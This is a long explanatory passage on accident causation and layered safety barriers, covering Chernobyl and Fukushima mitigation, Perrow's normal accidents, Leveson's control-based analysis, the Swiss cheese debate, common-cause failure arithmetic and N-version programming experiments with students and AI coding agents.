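Soviet authorities gave iodine to people in Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl plant, and evacuated them the day after the explosion. But in much of the countryside, families went on drinking local milk because nobody warned them in time. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people in Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-affected parts of Russia who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. The United Nations committee on radiation concluded that iodine-131 had probably caused a large share of them. Only 15 of these patients had died by then, because surgeons can usually treat thyroid cancer. Treatment, a late form of mitigation, therefore saved most of the people whom the earlier measures had failed to protect.

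Poland responded faster. Its monitoring stations detected the fallout on 28 April, before Moscow had announced the accident, and officials began giving out iodine the next day. *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident* (Nauman and Wolff, 1993) reports that about 10.5 million children and 7 million adults took it. Serious side effects were very rare. The government also restricted fresh milk and supplied powdered milk for small children. Poland's response shows that a country can give iodine to millions of people within days, but we can't infer from it how many cancers the tablets prevented, because Poland received much less fallout than Belarus or Ukraine.

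Better evidence on that point comes from *Risk of Thyroid Cancer After Exposure to 131I in Childhood* (2005). Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues compared 276 young people with thyroid cancer in Belarus and Russia to 1,300 without it. Among those with similar radiation doses, children who had taken iodine supplements had about a third of the radiation-related risk of those who had not, though the true figure could be anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths.

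### The harm done by evacuation at Fukushima

Evacuation is the most drastic form of mitigation after a reactor accident, and at Fukushima it killed many people it was meant to protect. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the plant's cooling, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, and about 160,000 people eventually moved away. Staff had to put hospital patients on buses with little medical care, and more than 50 died during the journey or soon afterwards, from causes such as cold and dehydration.

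*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2013), by Shuhei Nomura and colleagues, used the records of 715 residents at five homes between 20 and 40 kilometres from the plant. The death rate after the disaster was about 2.7 times the rate before it. The distance travelled made no clear difference, but the first move was more dangerous than later ones. The change in death rate varied widely between homes, from no increase to almost three times the previous rate, which suggests that careful preparation could have prevented many of the deaths.

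Estimates of the evacuation's death toll vary because they count different deaths. Fukushima Prefecture has certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, well above the roughly 1,600 people whom the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. Some of the certified victims had lost their homes to the tsunami and would have had to move anyway. In their study of the reactor shutdown, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi gave a narrower estimate, attributing 1,232 deaths to the evacuation. On any of these figures, evacuation did far more measurable harm than radiation. The United Nations committee has found no illness among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation, though this is partly because so many of them had left.

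Whether the government should have moved people for so long depends on what they would have lost by staying. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues examined this in *J-value Assessment of Relocation Measures Following the Nuclear Power Plant Accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi* (2017). The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that it would be reasonable to spend on it. The method starts from an index of the quality of life:

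*Q* = *G*^(1−*ε*) × *X*

Here *G* is income per person, *X* is the average number of years people have left to live, and *ε* measures how quickly extra income loses its value. A safety measure raises *X*, but paying for it lowers *G*. The most people should reasonably spend is the amount that leaves *Q* unchanged. A measure that raises *X* by a small fraction *x* is worth about a fraction *x* / (1 − *ε*) of income. A J-value above 1 means people give up more income than the extra life is worth to them.

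Waddington and colleagues estimated that in the worst-affected town near Fukushima, staying would have shortened the average life by about three months. For somebody with 40 years left, that is about 0.6 per cent of their remaining life. If *ε* is 0.9, avoiding the loss is worth about 6 per cent of income over those 40 years, or roughly two and a half years' income. They concluded that relocation cost too much for the method to support moving any of the 160,000 long term. For Chernobyl, the method supported moving between 26 and 62 per cent of the roughly 115,000 people relocated in 1986, and none of the 220,000 moved after 1990.

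These results apply to long-term relocation and are not evidence against the evacuation of the first few days. The officials who ordered that evacuation did not know how much radiation would escape, and could reasonably fear a much larger release than the one that occurred. Their uncertainty was a weaker justification once instruments had mapped the fallout. The method also leaves out a good deal, including children's greater sensitivity to radiation, because it uses average life expectancy, and the question of what a government should do if people are too frightened to stay. Even so, the case for using relocation sparingly is strong, because it would hold even if the J-value were wrong by a fairly wide margin. A better plan would keep frail patients indoors until staff could move them safely, and would let people return as soon as radiation measurements allowed.

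### Which disasters leave time to respond

Poland had a day or two to act and Fukushima's officials had a few hours, but some disasters would leave no time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort the largest risks by how they grow. A *large* risk, such as a big asteroid impact, is already global when it first does damage. A *leverage* risk starts small and becomes enormous in one or a few steps. A *cascading* risk also starts small but grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does.

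Response is best suited to cascading risks, where speed matters greatly. If the number of infections doubles every three days, a delay of nine days means eight times as many cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting the damage early and keeping plans ready to use immediately. The plans must also survive the disaster, so instructions for a power cut should also be kept on paper. Some cascades are much harder to stop. A disease with a long incubation period can spread widely before anyone notices it, and a cascade that destroys trust makes it harder for people to cooperate against it.

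A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm is a leverage risk. A sensor or computer wrongly reports an attack, a leader believes the report, and a few people in the chain of command turn a technical fault into a war. Something like this nearly happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The recovery interval was very short, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries and nobody can recall it after launch.

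Leverage leaves responders few chances to intervene, but each chance is valuable because blocking a single step would stop the whole sequence. It therefore makes sense to find the steps in advance and concentrate on them. A government could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor before anyone acts on a warning, or protect its weapons well enough that its leaders don't have to act at once. Once a full nuclear exchange has begun, the main protection left is whatever helps survivors carry on, such as food stores in case smoke blocks the sunlight that crops need.

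Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, apply a similar chain to artificial intelligence. Somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Most efforts to control advanced AI act on the first two steps, by restricting what developers build or who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this is not enough. Training costs keep falling, so more groups can build a given system. They cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for training the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and a company's offer two years later to match it for a tenth of the price. Users can also remove safeguards, thieves can steal models, and restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want society to adapt at the three later steps as well. If a criminal uses AI to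 write deceptive emails, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful. Adaptation takes time, so it cannot replace restrictions on development and access if an AI system could do irreversible damage quickly.

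## The case that the chain picture misleads

Bans, barriers and recovery all depend on picturing an accident as a chain from a hazard through an error to harm. Some sociologists, engineers and psychologists think this picture is wrong for complex systems such as reactors, spacecraft and hospitals. A catastrophe in such a system may have no first error and no single sequence of steps to interrupt.

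Their criticism could undermine both the belief that causes follow one another in a line and the practice of sorting safety measures into prohibition, intermediate measures and mitigation. The two should be judged separately, because someone who no longer believes in the line still has to choose among measures.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow based his recommendation to abandon nuclear power on a theory he developed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. As he explains in *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia summary of the theory, designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes, so engineers add alarms and spare equipment. These safeguards cope well with single failures. But two or more small failures can occasionally combine in a way that no designer foresaw, and the combination can defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.

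Perrow thought two properties make a system vulnerable to this. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, for example because they sit close together or share a connection. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. Perrow would call an assembly line *linear*, because a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. *Tight coupling* means that steps must follow one another in a fixed order with little delay or slack, so a failure spreads before anybody can work out what is happening.

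| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, rail transport |
| **Complex** | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |

Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to what Perrow calls *system accidents*. He describes these as "normal" because such systems cannot avoid them, even though they are rare. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail quickly, but it is simple enough for engineers to understand why it failed. A university is complex and produces surprises all the time, but because it is loosely coupled, it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

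At Three Mile Island, four failures occurred together. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one alone. The combination produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the cooling water, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

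Recovery is hard in such a system because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, while complexity requires freedom for the people closest to the equipment. Only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow saw no clear way to have both central control and local freedom without a costly redesign.

He also doubted that more safeguards would help, because each one is another part that can fail and affect the rest. Counting pairs of parts that could affect each other gives a rough measure of the problem. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 such pairs. Adding ten safety devices raises that to 5,995, so 10 per cent more parts bring 21 per cent more possible interactions. Most of these pairs will never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Designers can reduce the number of pairs by separating parts. Splitting the original 100 into ten unconnected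 groups of ten leaves only 450 pairs.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that redundancy (spare equipment that can take over) adds complexity, but object that Perrow considered no other way for engineers to improve safety. Air traffic control, for example, became safe largely through separation. Its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how aircraft pass from one to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. The objection is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and loosely coupled, as well as abandoning them or scaling them back.

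All three of Perrow's remedies act near the start of Haddon's list. His theory is therefore an argument against relying on added barriers, but not against comparing early measures with late ones.

His later work supports the chain picture more than his theory would suggest. He concluded that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He also noticed that hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a disaster like Bhopal, but only one had. The American government counted 17 releases with the same potential in the United States over 20 years. To kill thousands, a release also needed a large quantity of poison, the right wind, people living nearby who had no warning, and a poor emergency response. If any one of these had been missing, it might have killed few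 people. Each condition is a place to intervene, even if the release began in a way nobody could have predicted.

### The part that came loose at Fermi

A safety device caused an accident at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. The reactor used liquid sodium to cool its fuel, and a cone below the core guided the flow. In 1959 engineers fitted a piece of zirconium to the cone to limit the damage if the reactor vessel broke and lost its coolant.

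According to Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, operators noticed abnormal temperatures some years later and suspected a blockage. They rearranged some of the fuel assemblies to investigate, then restarted the reactor. On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms sounded while the reactor was at about 30 per cent of full power, and the operators shut it down. The zirconium had broken off and blocked 97 per cent of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted.

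On a diagram of the error-to-harm chain, this device would appear near the end, as protection against an accident already under way. In practice it started one by interfering with ordinary cooling. A designer who considered the zirconium only in connection with a broken vessel would have missed this danger.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Suppose that an accident would happen *f* times a year without a device, that the device stops a share *s* of those accidents, and that it causes *h* new ones a year. The device reduces the number of accidents only if

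*h* < *s* × *f*

If a vessel breaks once in 10,000 years and the device works nine times in ten (both invented figures), the device prevents 0.00009 accidents a year, so it is worth having only if it causes less than one accident in about 11,000 years. A device that guards against a very rare event therefore has to be extremely unlikely to cause trouble itself. This comparison is too strict for Fermi, because a broken vessel would have been much worse than two damaged fuel assemblies, but a designer who ignores *h* will overrate every barrier.

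The Fermi accident is weaker evidence that nobody can foresee such accidents. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, it repeated almost every key aspect of a partial meltdown seven years earlier at another sodium-cooled reactor, in California. Touran also draws straightforward lessons from it, which are to make coolant inlets hard to block, keep parts that can break off out of the core, and install instruments that detect a blockage early.

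### Accidents in which every part works

The accidents Perrow describes begin with parts that fail. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further and describes accidents in which no part failed.

One of them happened at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled both the catalyst entering a reactor and the water that cooled it. The programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every control as it was. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as programmed. But it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part had worked,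 so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way in December 1999. The software was designed to switch off the descent engines when sensors on the lander's legs detected contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded high above the surface, the movement produced a brief false signal. The software registered it as a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Investigators inferred this from tests because the lander sent no data during its descent. If they were right, the software did what its specification required, and the mistake was in how engineers fitted the sensors and the software together.

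A spare part gives little protection against a mistake of that kind, and adding one can introduce new mistakes. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, in case one contained an error. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the part that managed the two versions, rather than from the much simpler control software.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A *safety constraint* is a condition that a system must always satisfy, such as keeping the engines running until the craft has landed. A controller enforces it, much as a thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range. The controller may be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. It gives an instruction, receives feedback on the result, and uses a model of the situation to choose the next instruction. An accident happens when this loop fails to enforce the constraint,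 perhaps because feedback is missing or the model is wrong. On the Polar Lander, the software's record of the craft's position was wrong. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, managers did not act adequately on feedback from engineers, who had warned about how the rocket's rubber seals behaved in cold weather.

Leveson also objects that investigators choose where a chain begins and how to explain its links. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. One of them typed "R", the chart's label for Rozo, but the flight computer used that letter for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that fit these events, from the crew's failure to check the entry to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. An investigator who stopped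 at the pilot's error would leave the mismatch between the chart and the computer uncorrected, and another crew could make the same mistake.

This undermines the idea of a single root cause, but it also adds places to intervene. An airline could train its crews, a publisher could correct the chart and a manufacturer could redesign the display.

Leveson's account of Bhopal is harder to reconcile with the idea of finding one step to block. The company had turned off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff until almost any slip could have led to a major accident. A worker left out a metal disk that should have sealed a pipe during washing. Leveson thinks that if he had fitted it, something else would have set off a disaster. If she is right, there is reason to doubt the value of blocking the particular error that caused the last accident. Her account is also a good argument for Kletz's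 advice to keep stocks of dangerous chemicals small.

### What a control analysis looks for

Leveson and her colleagues turned the theory into a method called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. For every instruction, they ask whether it would be dangerous to:

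- omit it
- give it in the wrong circumstances
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might do any of these things, including reasons that involve no breakdown.

An older method, *failure modes and effects analysis*, starts with each part and traces what would follow if it failed. An engineer using it on the Mars Polar Lander would consider what would happen if a leg sensor broke. With STPA, the engineer would start from the instruction to cut the engines and ask when it would be dangerous. One obvious answer is before landing, so the engineer would look for reasons the instruction might come too early, including a working sensor triggered by the leg's movement. Knowing about the crash makes it easy to ask the right question.

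There is little controlled evidence on whether STPA finds more problems in practice. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, software engineers in Stuttgart, published an experiment in which 21 students analysed a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students used STPA, failure modes and effects analysis, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it. They found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but as beginners they took longer to use it. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use. The experiment offers only modest support for Leveson, because the group was small and it did not test whether the requirements would prevent accidents.

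*Safety-III*, a more recent paper by Leveson on healthcare, describes a real case in which a hospital nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery and the patient came to harm. A simple chain would start with her omission, but she had never given the drug in similar cases, and it had never mattered. This operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told her that it required the drug. The electronic record did not specify who was responsible, the doctor was also confused, and there was no procedure for checking. The hospital learned all this only when investigators used Leveson's approach after the third such event.

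An investigator following Reason could have found the same weaknesses by looking for latent conditions. But Leveson's method directs investigators to ask about feedback and responsibility every time, so they are less likely to stop at the nurse's actions.

### Success and failure from the same behaviour

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, questions whether errors are a separate kind of behaviour. People at work constantly adjust what they do to fit the time, staff and information they have. These adjustments usually succeed, which is why the work gets done, but occasionally several combine badly and somebody gets hurt. Success and failure therefore come from the same variability in performance. Hollnagel concludes that safety specialists should study how work normally goes right, an approach he calls *Safety-II*. He also warns that restricting variability to prevent bad outcomes would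 prevent good ones too.

Leveson finds the idea of things going right too vague to use. A chemical plant can meet its production target while it poisons the surrounding area, so more success of that kind does not mean less harm. She adds that people who get away with a shortcut discover the limit only when they cross it.

She also defends some restrictions on what people may do. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, although in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. She judges that attackers are the more likely danger, so the lock is still worth having.

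Leveson is less persuasive when she complains that she cannot understand Hollnagel's claim that things happen in the same way regardless of the outcome. Her own case of the missing drug illustrates it. The nurse did what she had always done and only the operation had changed, so an investigator looking for an unusual act would have found none.

Hollnagel's argument counts mainly against barriers that restrict people, such as rigid procedures, and much less against removing a hazard. When a ward removes its concentrated potassium chloride, nurses can still adapt their work in almost every way that might help a patient.

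His argument also favours recovery, but people can adapt only if the design allows it. As Leveson points out, they need accurate information and a way to act on it in time. A hospital without a backup generator can't rely on its staff's ingenuity during a power cut.

### What the defenders reply

Many of these critics object to Reason's Swiss cheese model. Leveson has described it as a new version of the domino model that Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, published in 1931. In Heinrich's model, the first domino falls and knocks over all the others.

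Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, replies in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023) that this criticism misreads Reason's model, because when one barrier fails, the next one normally stops the accident. He calls each barrier failure a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it, although it could not have caused the accident alone. Any accident has endless such causes, including the victim's decision to come to work that day. Investigators should therefore concentrate on the ones somebody can control, which can make the next accident less likely without anyone having to predict it.

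Hopkins is right that the model is not a row of dominoes, though a but-for cause explains only the accident that happened. Leveson's point about Bhopal concerns the other accidents that could have happened there. If ten equally likely routes lead to a toxic release, blocking the one that caused the last release cuts the risk by only a tenth. Perrow adds that investigators who find two unusual conditions after an accident tend to blame them, but nobody checks the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

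Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, reply that the critics have attacked one simple drawing from 2000 and overlooked Reason's other versions. A 1993 diagram includes a path by which managers' decisions weaken barriers without any error by front-line staff, and a 1995 diagram includes feedback between levels of an organisation. Larouzee and Le Coze also point to the critics' motives, arguing that researchers make their names by challenging established theories and consultants profit by selling new ones. But Reason also jointly ran a consultancy, and neither side's income is evidence of whose argument is sound.

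Reason made the most important concession in *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents* (2006), a report he wrote with Hollnagel and Jean Pariès for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol. He admitted that the model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods". No experiment could show it to be wrong, and he had never intended it as a scientific theory of that kind. Its popularity is therefore not evidence that accidents happen as it suggests.

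The Swiss cheese model's value as a shared picture is also doubtful, because people who agree to apply it may understand it quite differently. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable using the model. Only about half correctly read the arrow as a path towards an accident, and 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Most agreed that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier.

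### Choosing measures without a full theory of causes

People who reject the chain picture can still rank their options. Leveson rejects linear causes, yet in *Safety-III* she gives a ranking similar to Haddon's. She says designers should eliminate a hazard if they can, otherwise make it rarer, and as a last resort reduce its impact.

Leveson's example is the tubing that carries drugs, oxygen and liquid food to patients. If all the tubes have the same connectors, a nurse can attach one to the wrong place. Manufacturers can prevent this by giving tubes with different uses connectors that don't fit each other, though universal connectors are cheaper. A hospital that keeps universal connectors can reduce mistakes with rules and checks. It can also give staff a way to detect and reverse a wrong connection before it does serious harm. She thinks it is usually safest to prevent wrong connections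 and also provide a way to reverse them.

People can make these choices while knowing little about causes, as Haddon pointed out. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a ship can carry without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. But whoever chooses a measure needs to know how it will affect the rest of the system. In July 1915 the passenger ship Eastland rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The ship had long been unstable, and a few weeks earlier its owners had made it more top-heavy by adding lifeboats and rafts.

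## Whether successive barriers fail independently

An added safeguard often gives less protection than its designers calculated, usually because it fails on the same occasions as the safeguards already in place. The probability that every barrier fails equals the product of their individual failure probabilities only if the barriers are independent, meaning that each is just as likely to work when the others have failed as at any other time. Several barriers that tend to fail together may give little more protection than one.

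### The beta factor

Suppose that two barriers each fail on 1 per cent of the occasions when somebody needs them. If the failures are unrelated, both barriers fail on 1 per cent of 1 per cent of occasions, or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables the other as well, such as a power cut. Engineers call this fraction the *beta factor*, written *β*. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of Norwegian lecture slides, K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975. If *q* is the chance that each barrier fails, the chance that both fail is

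*P* = [(1 − *β*) × *q*]² + *β* × *q*

The squared part covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and *β* × *q* covers failures with a shared cause. With *q* at 0.01 and *β* at 0.1, the squared part is 0.000081 and the shared part is 0.001. Together they come to about 0.11 per cent, 11 times the figure for independent barriers, and more than nine tenths of that comes from shared causes.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers both fail | Three barriers all fail |
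|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 20% | 0.206% | 0.200% |

If barriers fail independently, adding a third cuts the risk by a factor of a hundred. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, it cuts the risk by less than a tenth. Halving the shared fraction reduces the risk much more, even with only two barriers. An organisation that already has two similar pumps may therefore gain more by moving one to another building than by buying a third. The formula somewhat understates the benefit of a third pump, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every barrier, and in practice some may survive.

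The shared fraction is hard to estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist that scores features such as separation, training and procedures. Its estimates can range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, and the scores depend on expert judgement.

Records of real failures suggest that engineers have underestimated how often barriers fail together. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposed that 11 to 20 per cent of failures, depending on the equipment, be treated as having a shared cause, where an industry handbook had used 5 to 7 per cent. For emergency shutdown valves, the figure rose from 5 to 12 per cent. If each of two valves fails 1 per cent of the time, that change more than doubles the calculated chance that both fail.

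Some of the installations had no shared failures among certain kinds of equipment, while others had a great many. For American reactors, *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists estimates that about 2 to 5 per cent of failure events in a pair of similar components disable both. The oil and gas study counted events differently, so these estimates do not show that reactors are better protected.

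### Programs written separately that fail together

Software allows a cleaner test of independence than machinery, because researchers can run many programs on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts usually wear out at different times. Programs don't wear out, but a mistake in one is there from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

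*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large experiment that tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. (Nancy Leveson later developed the control theory of accidents.) Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

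The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right result on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of these inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on about 127 inputs, a tenth as many.

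Students at different universities made the same mistakes. A program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed together in the million tests. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for one of these angles.

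A likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a version of this idea that goes back to the researchers Eckhardt and Lee. If *a* and *b* are the chances that two barriers fail in a given case, then across all cases

P(both fail) = mean of *a* × mean of *b* + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The last term, the *covariance*, is positive if the two barriers tend to be weak in the same cases. Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails 1 per cent of the time overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a 0.01 per cent chance that both fail. But one input in ten is hard and both programs fail on one in a hundred of those, so the true figure is 0.1 per cent, which is ten times higher even though neither programmer copied the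 other.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs, and they did not conclude that using several versions was useless. But they advised against relying on the method where a failure could kill people until there was more evidence.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 programs never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

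Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The specification includes a condition about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle often contains them. For example, if the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but they fit inside a circle whose diameter is the distance between the two end points.

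Using a different programming language did little to prevent the same mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Programs from different companies' coding tools also often failed on identical inputs.

Ron and colleagues still found that combining programs was useful. They formed every possible group of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs.

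The average slightly overstates the benefit of voting because one very bad program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting nearly always overruled that program because the others did not share its mistakes, but it chose the wrong answer when two of the three programs had the same mistake about circles. Voting therefore removed the separate mistakes but almost none of the shared ones. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, almost as many as the 419 on which the programs in each language failed together.

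### Backup power at Fukushima

Shared failures in machinery often have a physical cause. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the *root cause* of a failure from the *coupling factor*, a feature that exposes several components to the same cause. For example, two pumps may share a design, a room, a maintenance crew or a set of instructions.

At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the root cause was a tsunami, and the coupling factor was that most of the backup power equipment was low down and close to the sea. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and diesel generators started automatically. Less than an hour later, a wave about 14 metres high reached the site, where the company had prepared for one of about 6 metres. Water flooded the basements that housed most of the generators and switchboards, and wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled many of the generators.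 Only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators kept supplying power.

If each generator failed independently one time in a hundred, the chance of 12 failing together would be one in a trillion trillion. But one high wave could flood them together, so the actual danger depended on the chance of such a wave. Adding more generators in the same basement would not have reduced that danger, because they would have flooded too.

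The plant's engineers had introduced some variety. Three of the generators were air-cooled instead of seawater-cooled. Two of them stood in a separate building and stayed dry, but they were useless because the flood had reached their switchboards. The third, at reactor 6, kept running, and operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6, which both shut down safely. Those two reactors also stood about 3 metres higher than the others, three of which melted down.

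A designer can easily remove one shared weakness and leave another. Cooling the two dry generators with air removed their dependence on the seawater pumps, but they still needed switchboards that could flood. Judging whether two barriers are independent requires tracing everything each one needs to work.

### How barriers decay unnoticed at Bhopal

Barriers can also fail one at a time, over months, without anything appearing to go wrong. At Bhopal in December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, and started a reaction that turned the liquid to gas. The plant had several defences against this:

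- A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cold, but managers had shut it down months earlier.
- A scrubber, which neutralises gas with caustic soda, was on standby.
- A flare tower should have burned escaping gas, but workers had removed a section of its pipe for repair.
- A spare tank that should have been empty already held some of the chemical, and operators did not use it.
- Water jets could not reach the top of the stack where the gas came out.

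Repairs alone might not have been enough, because the scrubber and flare were too small for such a large release. But working refrigeration would have slowed the reaction and given the operators more time.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why organisations let this happen. When several barriers guard against the same accident, disabling one has no visible effect. One manager can turn off the refrigeration and another can delay repairs to the flare, and each will see lower bills and no leak. Whether either decision is safe depends on the other, but the managers may not know about each other's decisions. Rasmussen argued that under steady pressure to save money and effort, everyone moves gradually towards the limit of safe operation, until an ordinary slip sets off the accident.

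The extra barriers therefore help to hide the decay. People find out quickly when a plant's only barrier is broken, but in a plant with five, four can be out of order while production continues normally.

Budget pressure also makes barriers fail at the same time. Suppose that each of five barriers is out of order 10 per cent of the time in a normal year and 50 per cent of the time in a year of heavy cuts, and that one year in ten has heavy cuts. Each barrier is then out of order 14 per cent of the time on average. If the failures were independent, the chance that all five were out at once would be 0.14⁵, or about 1 in 19,000. But the chance is 1 in 32 in a year of cuts, and it averages about 1 in 320 over all years. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk by a factor of nearly 60, even though no flood or power cut disables the barriers together.

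### A mistaken assumption at the Large Hadron Collider

Barriers can fail together, even when all are in good repair, if their designers made the same wrong assumption. CERN's engineers sized the Large Hadron Collider's relief valves for a helium leak of about 2 kilograms a second, the worst they thought credible. In the accident of September 2008, helium escaped at roughly ten times that rate. The valves opened as they should but could not release the gas fast enough, and the pressure pushed heavy magnets off their supports.

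An inspector who tested every valve beforehand would have found nothing wrong. An engineer who trusted the figure of 2 kilograms would have seen no need for the extra capacity of a spare for each valve. The only way to find the weakness was to question that figure. Sakharov treats the accident as an example of how safety knowledge has to grow, with engineers making a prediction, comparing it with what happens and correcting the model. CERN later assumed a much larger leak and fitted more relief valves.

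Nobody was hurt, partly because CERN kept people out of that part of the tunnel during the tests. This precaution did not rely on anyone knowing how quickly helium would escape, so it was more independent of the valves than another set of valves would have been.

### Guards who rely on other guards

People, unlike valves, know about the other barriers and may behave differently because of them. The American political scientist Scott Sagan made this the basis of *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that adding guards at American nuclear sites, as many people wanted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure.

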